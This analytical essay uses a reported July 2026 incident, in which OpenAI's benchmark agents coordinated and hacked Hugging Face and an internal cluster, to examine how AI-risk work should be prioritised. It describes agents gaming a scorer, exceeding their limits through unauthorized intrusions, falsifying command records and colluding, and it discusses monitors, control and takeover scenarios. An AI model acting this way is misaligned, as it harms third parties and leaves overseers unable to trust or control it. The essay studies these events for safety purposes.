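Most cyber hardening plans assume that a person is behind the attack. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack, the agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to attack anyone. The incident is a useful test of predictions about the order of risks because it doesn't clearly match any of them.

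### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks were impossible. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. According to its technical report, the company switched off some of the safeguards its customers' models have, to measure the two models' full ability.

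The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They couldn't read all of this in that time, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

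OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on July 7, and each was supposed to work alone. On July 8, one that had concluded its task was impossible began leaving messages for others on a shared internal service. More than 50 agents were using this message board within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by July 13. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they could have submitted correct answers immediately. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained by cheating, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for this.

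The agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the check they imagined. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the group. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the attack began the next day. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in, and about 700 took part overall. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data. Most stopped early on July 12, when their runs ended for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

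OpenAI's technical report explains the agents' behavior as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, which fits better with the agents already having the flags. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because securing the answers better would not have removed the motive to learn about the scorer, but letting agents report a broken task without penalty might have.

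Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway, while a few refused. About 7% of the transcripts contain a false record of at least one command. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, since their target was the automated scorer. That is only partly reassuring, because human investigators rely on the same records.

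OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and knew that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's own network, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert that day led OpenAI to discover its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, and it disclosed that role on July 21.

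There had been earlier warnings. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May 12, and an internal team saw some of this later that month. On June 27, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to an earlier message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

### Misalignment, software flaws and weak isolation

Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify a risk by asking whether correcting one kind of failure would greatly reduce it. By that test, the Hugging Face incident belongs in at least three categories.

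The incident was a misalignment problem because the agents pursued goals that OpenAI did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded it. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had learned to stop when a task was impossible would have had much less reason to look for help.

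It was also a cyber hardening problem. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in an outside supplier's software and in Hugging Face's systems. If engineers had found and fixed those flaws first, the agents would have needed another way in.

Finally, the incident was a laboratory security problem. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Both figures are OpenAI's own, and it had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the figures may overstate how well these safeguards would have worked at the time.

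Alignment research, cyber hardening and laboratory security were therefore all reasonable uses of AI labor afterward, and the choice among them depends on cost and speed. Suppose agents try to break out in 10% of such tests, find a way out in half of those attempts, and go unstopped in 80% of the cases where they find one. The chance of a serious incident is then 4% per test. If better monitoring reduced the share that go unstopped to 8%, the chance would fall to 0.4%. It would fall by the same amount if alignment training reduced break-out attempts to 1% of tests. If monitoring takes weeks and the training takes months, the developer should start with monitoring.

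But monitoring helps only where a developer installs it, while the effects of better training stay with a model wherever it runs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A developer that starts with monitoring should therefore use the time it gains to improve training.

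### Intrusions at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses three incidents, announced on July 30, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models did not have to escape, because the outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the open internet by mistake. Their instructions told them they had no internet access. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which it was supposed to have internet access.

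Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. A model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These incidents show that the problem isn't confined to one company, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many runs they came from.

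Anthropic attributes its incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, which may have led the models to explain away signs that the systems they were attacking were real. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also accepts that misleading instructions contributed.

To study the causes, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that it knew models could cheat on. In cybersecurity simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' systems. None of the released models Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can produce such behavior, but it doesn't prove that they caused the July incidents, and Anthropic does not claim they were the only cause. To satisfy a grader, the model was also willing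 to give advice on building biological weapons. A flaw that at first only teaches a model to cheat could therefore also make the model easier to misuse.

### What the developers moved

Developers responded to these dangers by moving people, compute and AI labor, which are easy to confuse. Anthropic's best-known staff move began in early April, before the July incidents. Anthropic started a company-wide effort to improve security and temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training new models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped most work on new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

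The move therefore can't be a reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It is better evidence that Anthropic was worried in the spring that Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers and that the company's own agents had become too numerous for its usual controls. In effect, Anthropic put laboratory security first for a few months.

OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment after July, but its account of the incident doesn't give the number. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several experienced people who left the company at about the same time, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. New staff can add hours of work without replacing the judgment of the people who used to direct that work.

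Both companies also interrupted training. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models by trial and error, for about a month. During that time, it flagged problems in more than 10% of them and reinstated those only after repairs. After the July incidents, it paused the riskier environments for several weeks. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses were meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

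OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it did not restart its large frontier run until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the added urgency to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The August pause therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI was more worried about misaligned agents or about what people could do with a model as capable as Astra.

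Misalignment was at least part of the concern. While its large run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller-scale training and tests to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. At the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning but was keeping some high-risk environments paused until people could review them.

Pausing a training run frees compute, but the developer can use it to serve customers instead of for safety. Monitoring more clearly shifts compute to safety. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, so monitoring takes about a sixth of the combined compute. Unlike a two-week pause, monitoring keeps using this compute for as long as the agents work.

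There is less information about AI labor. OpenAI used its own models to search its critical infrastructure for weaknesses and is building tools that will use them to attack its defenses regularly. Anthropic's models look for ways out of its test environments, and automated systems review its training tasks. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of model time in six days. Their analysis depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, which shows that an independent AI investigator can be hard to find at short notice.

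Neither company said in its August account of its response how many agent hours it moved. The companies described using those hours for laboratory security, monitoring and alignment. That is understandable, since failures in a developer's own systems harm it directly, but it makes their choices weak evidence of how urgent biodefense or governance capacity is.

More agents would not have solved every problem. Some flawed tasks stayed in Anthropic's training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms. A system that raised fewer false alarms might have helped more than one that reviewed more tasks.

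### Rankings that leave out dates

Three prominent lists of AI risks from 2026 are easy to misread as predictions about which will come first. Kokotajlo gave his in an interview recorded a week after OpenAI's disclosure. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists his five problems in reverse order of concern, beginning with the one that worries him least:

1. misuse by weak actors;
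2. the loss of nearly all jobs;
3. a third world war;
4. concentration of power;
5. loss of control.

He thinks misuse by weak actors is mostly manageable, except for biological weapons, where attackers may have the advantage. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if developers keep racing. He ranks risks by concern rather than by date, so widespread job losses, which worry him less, could easily come before a loss of control.

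Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, several of the problems he describes could arrive close together, and an allocator would have little time to finish work on one before starting on the next.

Amodei also numbers five risks in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in one country in about 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The first worry is that this country may have hostile goals of its own. The second is that terrorists could use it if it follows instructions. The third is that a dictator or company that controlled it could seize power. The fourth is that it could disrupt the economy even if none of these dangers applies. The fifth is the indirect effects of rapid change.

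The order of Amodei's list follows the logic of the thought experiment, so it isn't evidence that loss of control will come before bioterrorism, or that economic disruption will come only after the other dangers have passed.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) groups the ways AI could go badly into misuse, loss of control, concentration of power within a country, and a global shift toward authoritarian states. His own guess is a fifth possibility, a "hot mess" in which many problems add up and no single event or cause explains the result. If he is right, an allocator who looks only for the first catastrophe may miss smaller harms that build up gradually. The essay does not order these outcomes by date, and Barak asks readers not to take 2030 literally.

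The Hugging Face incident helps test a claim Barak made in his July 13 essay, before the incident was public. He argues that current models show "bounded misalignment," meaning they may do a task in the wrong way but do not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. Two models with different instructions should therefore not conspire against their users, so one can monitor the other.

The evidence is mixed. The agents' goal of fooling the scorer grew out of their assigned tasks, as Barak would expect, and OpenAI's monitors flagged the behavior when OpenAI later ran them on the records. But agents with different tasks formed a group, and some risked their own success to help it. This weakens the assumption that separate instructions are enough to prevent unintended cooperation between models. The incident did not test whether a monitor would have joined the group, because none was running on the evaluation.

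Barak and Kokotajlo agree more closely about misuse. Barak expects AI to eventually help cyber defenders more than attackers, although attackers may adopt it sooner, and he is less sure about biological weapons. Kokotajlo also thinks misuse is manageable except in biology. On both views, cyberattacks could come before biological misuse but pose less risk of catastrophe.

### From an incident to a forecast

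The 2026 incidents show that some of the most capable models already behave in misaligned ways, and that this behavior can cause real intrusions without a malicious user. They also show that large numbers of agents can make the problem worse by sharing what they learn. These incidents contradict the expectation that misalignment would remain theoretical until AI was much more capable than people.

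However, the risk that produces incidents first may not be the first to become catastrophic. The number of known cases depends heavily on how easy each risk is to observe. Developers run cyber tests thousands of times and record what the agents do, so they have many chances to see an agent misbehave. A terrorist group, by contrast, tries to hide its work, and a skilled thief may copy a model's weights without anyone noticing. A gradual loss of human influence may never produce an event that anyone would call an incident.

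Risks also differ in whether small failures come before large ones. Cyberattacks happen at every size, so people usually see minor ones first. An engineered pandemic could be the first successful attack of its kind, so a year without one is only weak evidence that the danger is not immediate.

A rough calculation shows how much the year's events might change a forecast. Suppose an allocator began 2026 thinking that misalignment and biological misuse were equally likely to cause the first catastrophe. An incident like July's might have had a 60% chance of happening in 2026 if misalignment comes first and a 40% chance if biological misuse does. The incident would then raise the probability of misalignment coming first from 50% to 60%. A year without a known biological attack might have had a 95% chance if misalignment comes first and a 90% chance if biological misuse does. That evidence would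 raise the probability only slightly further, to about 61%.

If the chances of the July incident were 80% and 20% instead, the final probability would be about 81%. An allocator who wants to move most of the labor therefore has to explain why such an incident would have been unlikely if another risk were going to come first. That is hard, because agents that cheat on tests could appear years before either catastrophe.

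Visible incidents also lead people to fix their causes. OpenAI is training its models to recognize impossible tasks and distrust instructions from other agents, so this exact failure is less likely to happen again. Kokotajlo is more worried about failures that stay hidden until it is too late, for example because a capable system knows it is misaligned and conceals it. Fixing visible behavior might not reduce this danger, and it could make people overconfident if they took the absence of further incidents as proof that the models were safe.

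The incidents are better evidence about the other half of the definition of the binding risk, which includes anything that ends the safe use of AI research labor. In 2026, misbehaving agents and weak isolation interrupted that use. OpenAI stopped all work with the research model and its derivatives, and both companies suspended some training and testing. The interruptions were temporary, but they affected the labor that developers would need for every other kind of protection.

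A developer with thousands of agents therefore has good reason to spend more agent time on monitoring, isolation and alignment, even if it still expects the first catastrophe to be biological. A health ministry that buys a small amount of agent time has little reason to take its agents off biodefense, because the July incident provided almost no evidence about when a biological attack might happen.

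## Dividing labor when the order of risks is uncertain

An allocator who has a probability that misalignment will come first, such as the 61% or 81% above, still has to decide how to divide labor based on it. The two-period model covered only the case where the order is known.

### Two risks and an unknown order

Let *q* be the probability that risk A is the one that can strike at the end of period 1. Otherwise it is risk B. The allocator has 100 early units and puts *x* of them on A and the rest on B. Each risk starts at 20% and shrinks with labor as before, so the chance of a catastrophe in period 1 is

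early risk = *q* × 0.2e^(−0.01*x*) + (1 − *q*) × 0.2e^(−0.01(100 − *x*)).

The allocator can ignore the second period for now, because whichever risk comes second will receive another 400 units. Moving a unit from B to A helps as long as the first term is larger than the second. The best split makes them equal:

*q* × e^(−0.01*x*) = (1 − *q*) × e^(−0.01(100 − *x*)).

Taking logarithms gives ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = 0.02*x* − 1, and therefore

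*x* = 50 + 50 × ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

| Chance that A comes first | Best early labor on A | Early risk with the best split | Early risk with everything on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| 60% | 70 | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| 70% | 92 | 11.1% | 11.2% |
| 80% | 100 | 9.9% | 9.9% |

When *q* is 0.5, the formula splits the labor evenly. It assigns all 100 units to A once *q* reaches about 0.73. Counting second-period risk as well raises this threshold only to about 0.74. If A is misalignment, it would get 72 units at a probability of 61% and all 100 at 81%.

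Small errors in *q* do little damage. When *q* is 60%, the best split is only half a percentage point better than putting everything on A. Large errors are more serious, because putting everything on A leaves an early risk of 7.4% if A comes first but 20% if B does. An even split gives 12.1% either way, so someone who distrusts all forecasts about the order may reasonably prefer it.

The best division also depends on the size of the budget. With *L* early units instead of 100, the best amount for A is *L*/2 + 50 × ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). A charity with 20 units should put everything on A once A is more than 55% likely to come first. A developer with 400 units should do so only above 98%, because it would run out of the most productive work on A before spending all 400. Budget size also matters with three risks. If their chances of coming first are 50%, 30% and 20%, the best division of 100 units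 is about 76, 24 and 0. With 400 units it is about 181, 130 and 89.

### When one loss is worse

If B would do *r* times as much harm as A, the allocator should minimize expected harm, and the formula becomes

*x* = 50 + 50 × ln(*q*/(*r*(1 − *q*))).

If A and B are equally likely to come first, A gets only 15 units if B is twice as bad, and none if B is more than about 2.7 times as bad. If A is 80% likely to come first, B gets all the early labor only if it is at least about 11 times as bad.

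Irreversibility affects the division of labor through *r*. For example, B might usually do the same repairable damage as A but have a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss 100 times as bad. B's expected harm would then be about six times A's. Even if A is 80% likely to come first, it should get only about 30 of the 100 units.

Uncertainty about the order strengthens the case for working on the worse risk. When the repairable cyberattack was certain to come first, a permanent loss of control had to be about 20 times as bad to justify any early labor and 148 times as bad to justify all of it. With a 10% chance that loss of control comes first, those thresholds fall to about 3 and 21, counting both periods.

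### From ten years to almost none

The time available for safety work is as uncertain as the order of the risks. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how hard governments and companies try to prevent an AI takeover, since their effort largely determines how long safety work can continue. An AI-generated abstract of the post summarizes the plans as follows.

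| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Almost none |

The abstract adds a Plan E, in which hardly anyone tries and the most useful work is persuading people to care. It puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Greenblatt's figure for Plan D as about 45%. All of these figures are one researcher's tentative judgments. According to the abstract, most effort should go into improving Plans C and D when each plan's probability is weighed along with its risk, even though Plan A looks much safer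 than the others.

An invented example shows how time changes the portfolio. A biological catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each month. A new defense takes six months to deploy and then halves that chance. The defense stops mattering at the handoff, when people let AI systems manage further AI development and its risks.

| Time until handoff | Months of protection | Reduction in total risk (percentage points) |
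|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 | 0.15 |
| 2 years | 18 | 0.9 |
| 10 years | 114 | 5.2 |

The same defense is worth about 35 times as much with ten years as with nine months. But a small chance of having a decade does not necessarily justify starting at once, because an allocator with a decade could also start later. If the allocator learned after a year that it had a decade, starting now instead of then would reduce total risk by only about 0.6 points. With a 10% chance of a decade and a 90% chance of nine months, most of the benefit of starting today comes from the nine-month case.

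### Plan C, with a lead of 1 to 12 months

The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* works out Plan C in detail. It assumes that a responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months and will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of a takeover. Greenblatt and his co-author think the plan's most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI.

In the roadmap, the company uses labor differently as AI becomes more capable. The first phase, preparation, lasts until AI roughly triples the labor going into AI research and development. In the second phase, AI becomes very useful for safety work but also capable enough to be dangerous. The company then stops making its models more capable and uses most of its lead for safety, partly because safety research should go faster at that stage, as the 0.6 estimate implies. It keeps some of the lead for the AI systems that take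 over the work, since they will also need time to make their successors safe.

For the first two phases, the roadmap divides safety research among six categories:

- control, which limits the harm that possibly misaligned systems can do;
- misalignment analogies, which are deliberately flawed systems that researchers build and study to test remedies;
- getting better safety work out of AI and making it fit for the handoff;
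- other science and interventions, such as interpretability;
- buying time;
- evaluating and demonstrating capabilities, so that governments and other companies understand the situation.

Greenblatt also guesses, with low confidence, that about half the value of the second category comes from systems that develop hidden goals more or less naturally, a third from looser analogies, and a sixth from systems that researchers train to imitate such behavior. The division of labor for the second phase depends on many assumptions, including that control is basically working and that the US government is open to persuasion.

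Biodefense and cyber defense are not among the six. The roadmap describes them as important, but less so in Plan C than in Plans A and B, because the company will soon have to hand off to a far more capable system. The company would still use AI for the easiest improvements. Updating DNA-screening software is probably one of these, but building a vaccine factory is not.

This reasoning is sound only if the handoff ends the need for today's defenses. That could happen because an aligned successor could build better ones, or because a hostile superintelligence might defeat the old ones. But if the successor is only moderately capable, or the handoff happens a year late, people will need the defenses for longer than planned. The roadmap is also written from the perspective of one company worried mainly about takeover. A health ministry has no lead to use up and can't arrange a handoff, so its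 best portfolio could be quite different in the same future.

### A decade by agreement

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation and not as a prediction. Without the agreement between the United States and China, superintelligence in the scenario would arrive in 2030. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives the main steps:

1. In 2029, both countries declare their large data centers, inspect each other's and pause the training of new models.
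2. In 2030, research resumes slowly and in the open, and most of the world has joined.
3. In 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable while researchers work on alignment.
4. In 2040, regulators loosen the limits, and people hand more and more control to AI systems they have good reason to trust.

The plan tries to keep progress reversible. Regulators steer it toward larger computers and away from better algorithms, because an operator can switch off a data center but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. Each country also builds its new data centers where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, the owner would be expected to destroy its chips before the rival could take them.

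One agreement would address several risks. The slower pace would give alignment research time. Outsiders could see how each model is trained, so a company would struggle to hide loyalties in one, making coups less likely. Data centers that only serve customers would stay private, 80,000 Hours reports. Dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders, so power would be less concentrated, and a dividend to citizens would replace lost wages. Model weights would stay secret because terrorists could use an open model to design biological weapons. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario also recommends substantial biodefense but strongly favors prevention.

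With ten years, an allocator could finish vaccine trials, new buildings and treaty equipment, and could correct early mistakes about which risk comes first. But Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, gives several reasons not to wait longer than a decade or two: treaties break down, hidden chips could support a secret project, and better hardware will eventually let small groups train dangerous models. The risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics also accumulate in the meantime. These are his own opinions, although he wrote some of the scenario's text.

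The main alternative is an indefinite halt, which the scenario calls Plan S. It makes sense for people who expect an agreement to last and see little safety benefit in studying more capable models. People who expect the agreement to eventually collapse have more reason to prefer Plan A, because they would want to use the time to learn from better models. The scenario leans toward Plan A, but one of its authors conceded in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S might be better.

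Critics note that the plan calls for building many new data centers during the slowdown, so if the agreement failed and nobody destroyed them, the race would resume with far more compute. One reader of the announcement feared that published research would lead to an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, which data center inspections would miss. *A short summary* adds that the plan gives too little attention to incentives for safety research. This is a serious gap for dividing labor, since ten years of AI labor will do little for alignment if companies use it on products.

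Hamamoto reports that five of the scenario's authors put the chance that governments will adopt Plan A at between 3% and 15%, compared with 25% to 50% for Plan D, a race at nearly full speed. One of them, Eli Lifland, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover under Plan A, 40% under Plan C and 25% under Plan D. His estimate implies a 28% risk of takeover under Plan A, four times Greenblatt's figure. Lifland and Greenblatt may be imagining different versions of the plan, but both think that more time makes a takeover much less likely. An allocator should prepare for having a decade, but not rely on getting it.

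### Work that serves several risks

Some work is useful whichever risk comes first. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, divide the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They include monitoring and access controls in their plans for both misuse and misalignment. A monitor can flag dangerous requests from people and dangerous actions by AI agents. Laboratory security makes it harder for a thief to steal a model and for a model to copy itself out of the lab.

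In the model, 10 units of shared work take the place of 5 units on A and 5 on B. Shared work is therefore worth some labor if a unit of it is more than half as effective against each risk as a unit of specialized work. This threshold applies whenever *q* is between about 0.27 and 0.73. If monitoring were 70% as effective against each risk, putting all 100 units into it at even odds would reduce the early risk to 9.9%, compared with 12.1% for the even split. If A were 90% likely to come first, shared work would have to be at least 77% as effective to be worth any labor.

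The model omits a weakness of shared work. If one monitor guards against both terrorists and misaligned agents, a single flaw in it exposes people to both. An allocator who relies heavily on a shared defense should assign some labor to protection that doesn't depend on it.

### Early starts on slow work

Alexander expects that preparing the equipment for verifying an AI agreement would take one or two years. If governments might sign an agreement in early 2029, as in the scenario, work that takes two years has to begin by early 2027.

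Reserving a modest share of early labor for the risk expected to come second can be enough. In the earlier example, late labor on a risk was only a quarter as effective unless that risk had received 20 units of groundwork in period 1. Suppose both risks need this groundwork and A is 90% likely to come first. Putting all 100 early units on A leaves a 14.8% chance of catastrophe over the two periods. Moving 20 of them to B cuts this to 10.0%, mostly because B will then be much easier to reduce if it comes second. At even odds, the allocator needs no special reserve because a 50/50 split already covers the groundwork for both.

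### A trigger agreed in advance

Allocators can agree in advance on triggers for moving labor, as governments could for emergency measures. The roadmap's phases work this way, since the company changes its priorities when AI reaches certain abilities. Agreeing early gives people time to prepare for the move and less chance to explain away bad news.

For example, a developer might consider biological misuse and misalignment equally likely to come first and plan to split its 100 early units evenly between them. Halfway through the period, after spending 25 on each, it will receive the results of a new, larger version of the novice biology trial, using current models. Its trigger is a finding that AI help at least doubles the share of beginners who complete the core tasks. The developer thinks this result has a 60% chance if biological misuse comes first and 15% if misalignment does.

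If the result appears, the probability that biological misuse comes first rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.15), or 80%. Under the rule, the developer then assigns all 50 remaining units to biodefense, for a total of 75 on biodefense and 25 on alignment. This lowers the early risk from 12.1% to 10.7%. Redirecting the 25 units that would have gone to alignment is worthwhile unless the developer loses about 18 of them in the changeover.

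The result has a 62.5% chance of not appearing. In that case, the probability for biological misuse falls to 32%, and the developer should send the remaining 50 units to alignment, which lowers the early risk to 11.4%. Nearly half the trial's benefit comes from acting on this outcome, so a good rule should also cover the absence of a warning.

The arithmetic leaves out much of what makes a trigger work. The developer has to name someone with the authority to move the agents. It also has to prepare test environments and reviewers in biology and set a date for reconsidering the move, and it should have an outside group run the trial. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for lacking actual decision procedures. Even if governments can see every training run, they still have to agree on which findings would make them stop one.

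An engineered pandemic or a gradual loss of human influence may give no warning clear enough to trigger a shift of research labor, so reserving some labor for these risks early is safer than planning to react.

### The case against hedging

Spreading labor over several risks makes sense in the model because the first units of labor on each risk do the most good. But many projects achieve nothing until they are finished. Suppose a project against either of two risks needs 60 units and then cuts that risk from 20% to 5%. Splitting 100 units evenly finishes neither project and leaves the early risk at 20%. If each risk is equally likely to come first, finishing one project chosen at random lowers the early risk to 12.5% on average. An allocator with several large projects and little labor should complete one before starting the next.

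Switching also takes time. Agents can take up a new subject within minutes, but the people who direct and check them can't. If reviewers need two weeks to learn each new subject, a team that changes subject every month loses nearly half of its checking time. Reacting to frequent small news about the order of risks would then do more harm than good, which is a reason to set a high threshold for a trigger and move labor rarely.

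People also disagree about whether a collection of useful projects is enough. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security. It argues that this list is about as much of a plan as people need for now, since work on any of these can improve the odds. Alexander objects to reacting to events as they come, because people who don't know what outcome they want can't choose well in an emergency. Both could be right at different scales. A charity can fund a useful project without a plan for the next 14 years, but governments deciding how long to delay superintelligence need to know what they want the delay to achieve.

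The world can be hedged even if some organizations aren't, because the formula applies to everyone's labor added together. If other organizations already have 50 units on misalignment and none on biodefense, a developer with 50 units should put all of them on biodefense at even odds. This lets each organization specialize and avoid most of the losses from switching between risks, if it knows what the others are doing. Developers publish little about how they divide their agents, so several could easily choose the same risk and leave another with almost nobody working on it.
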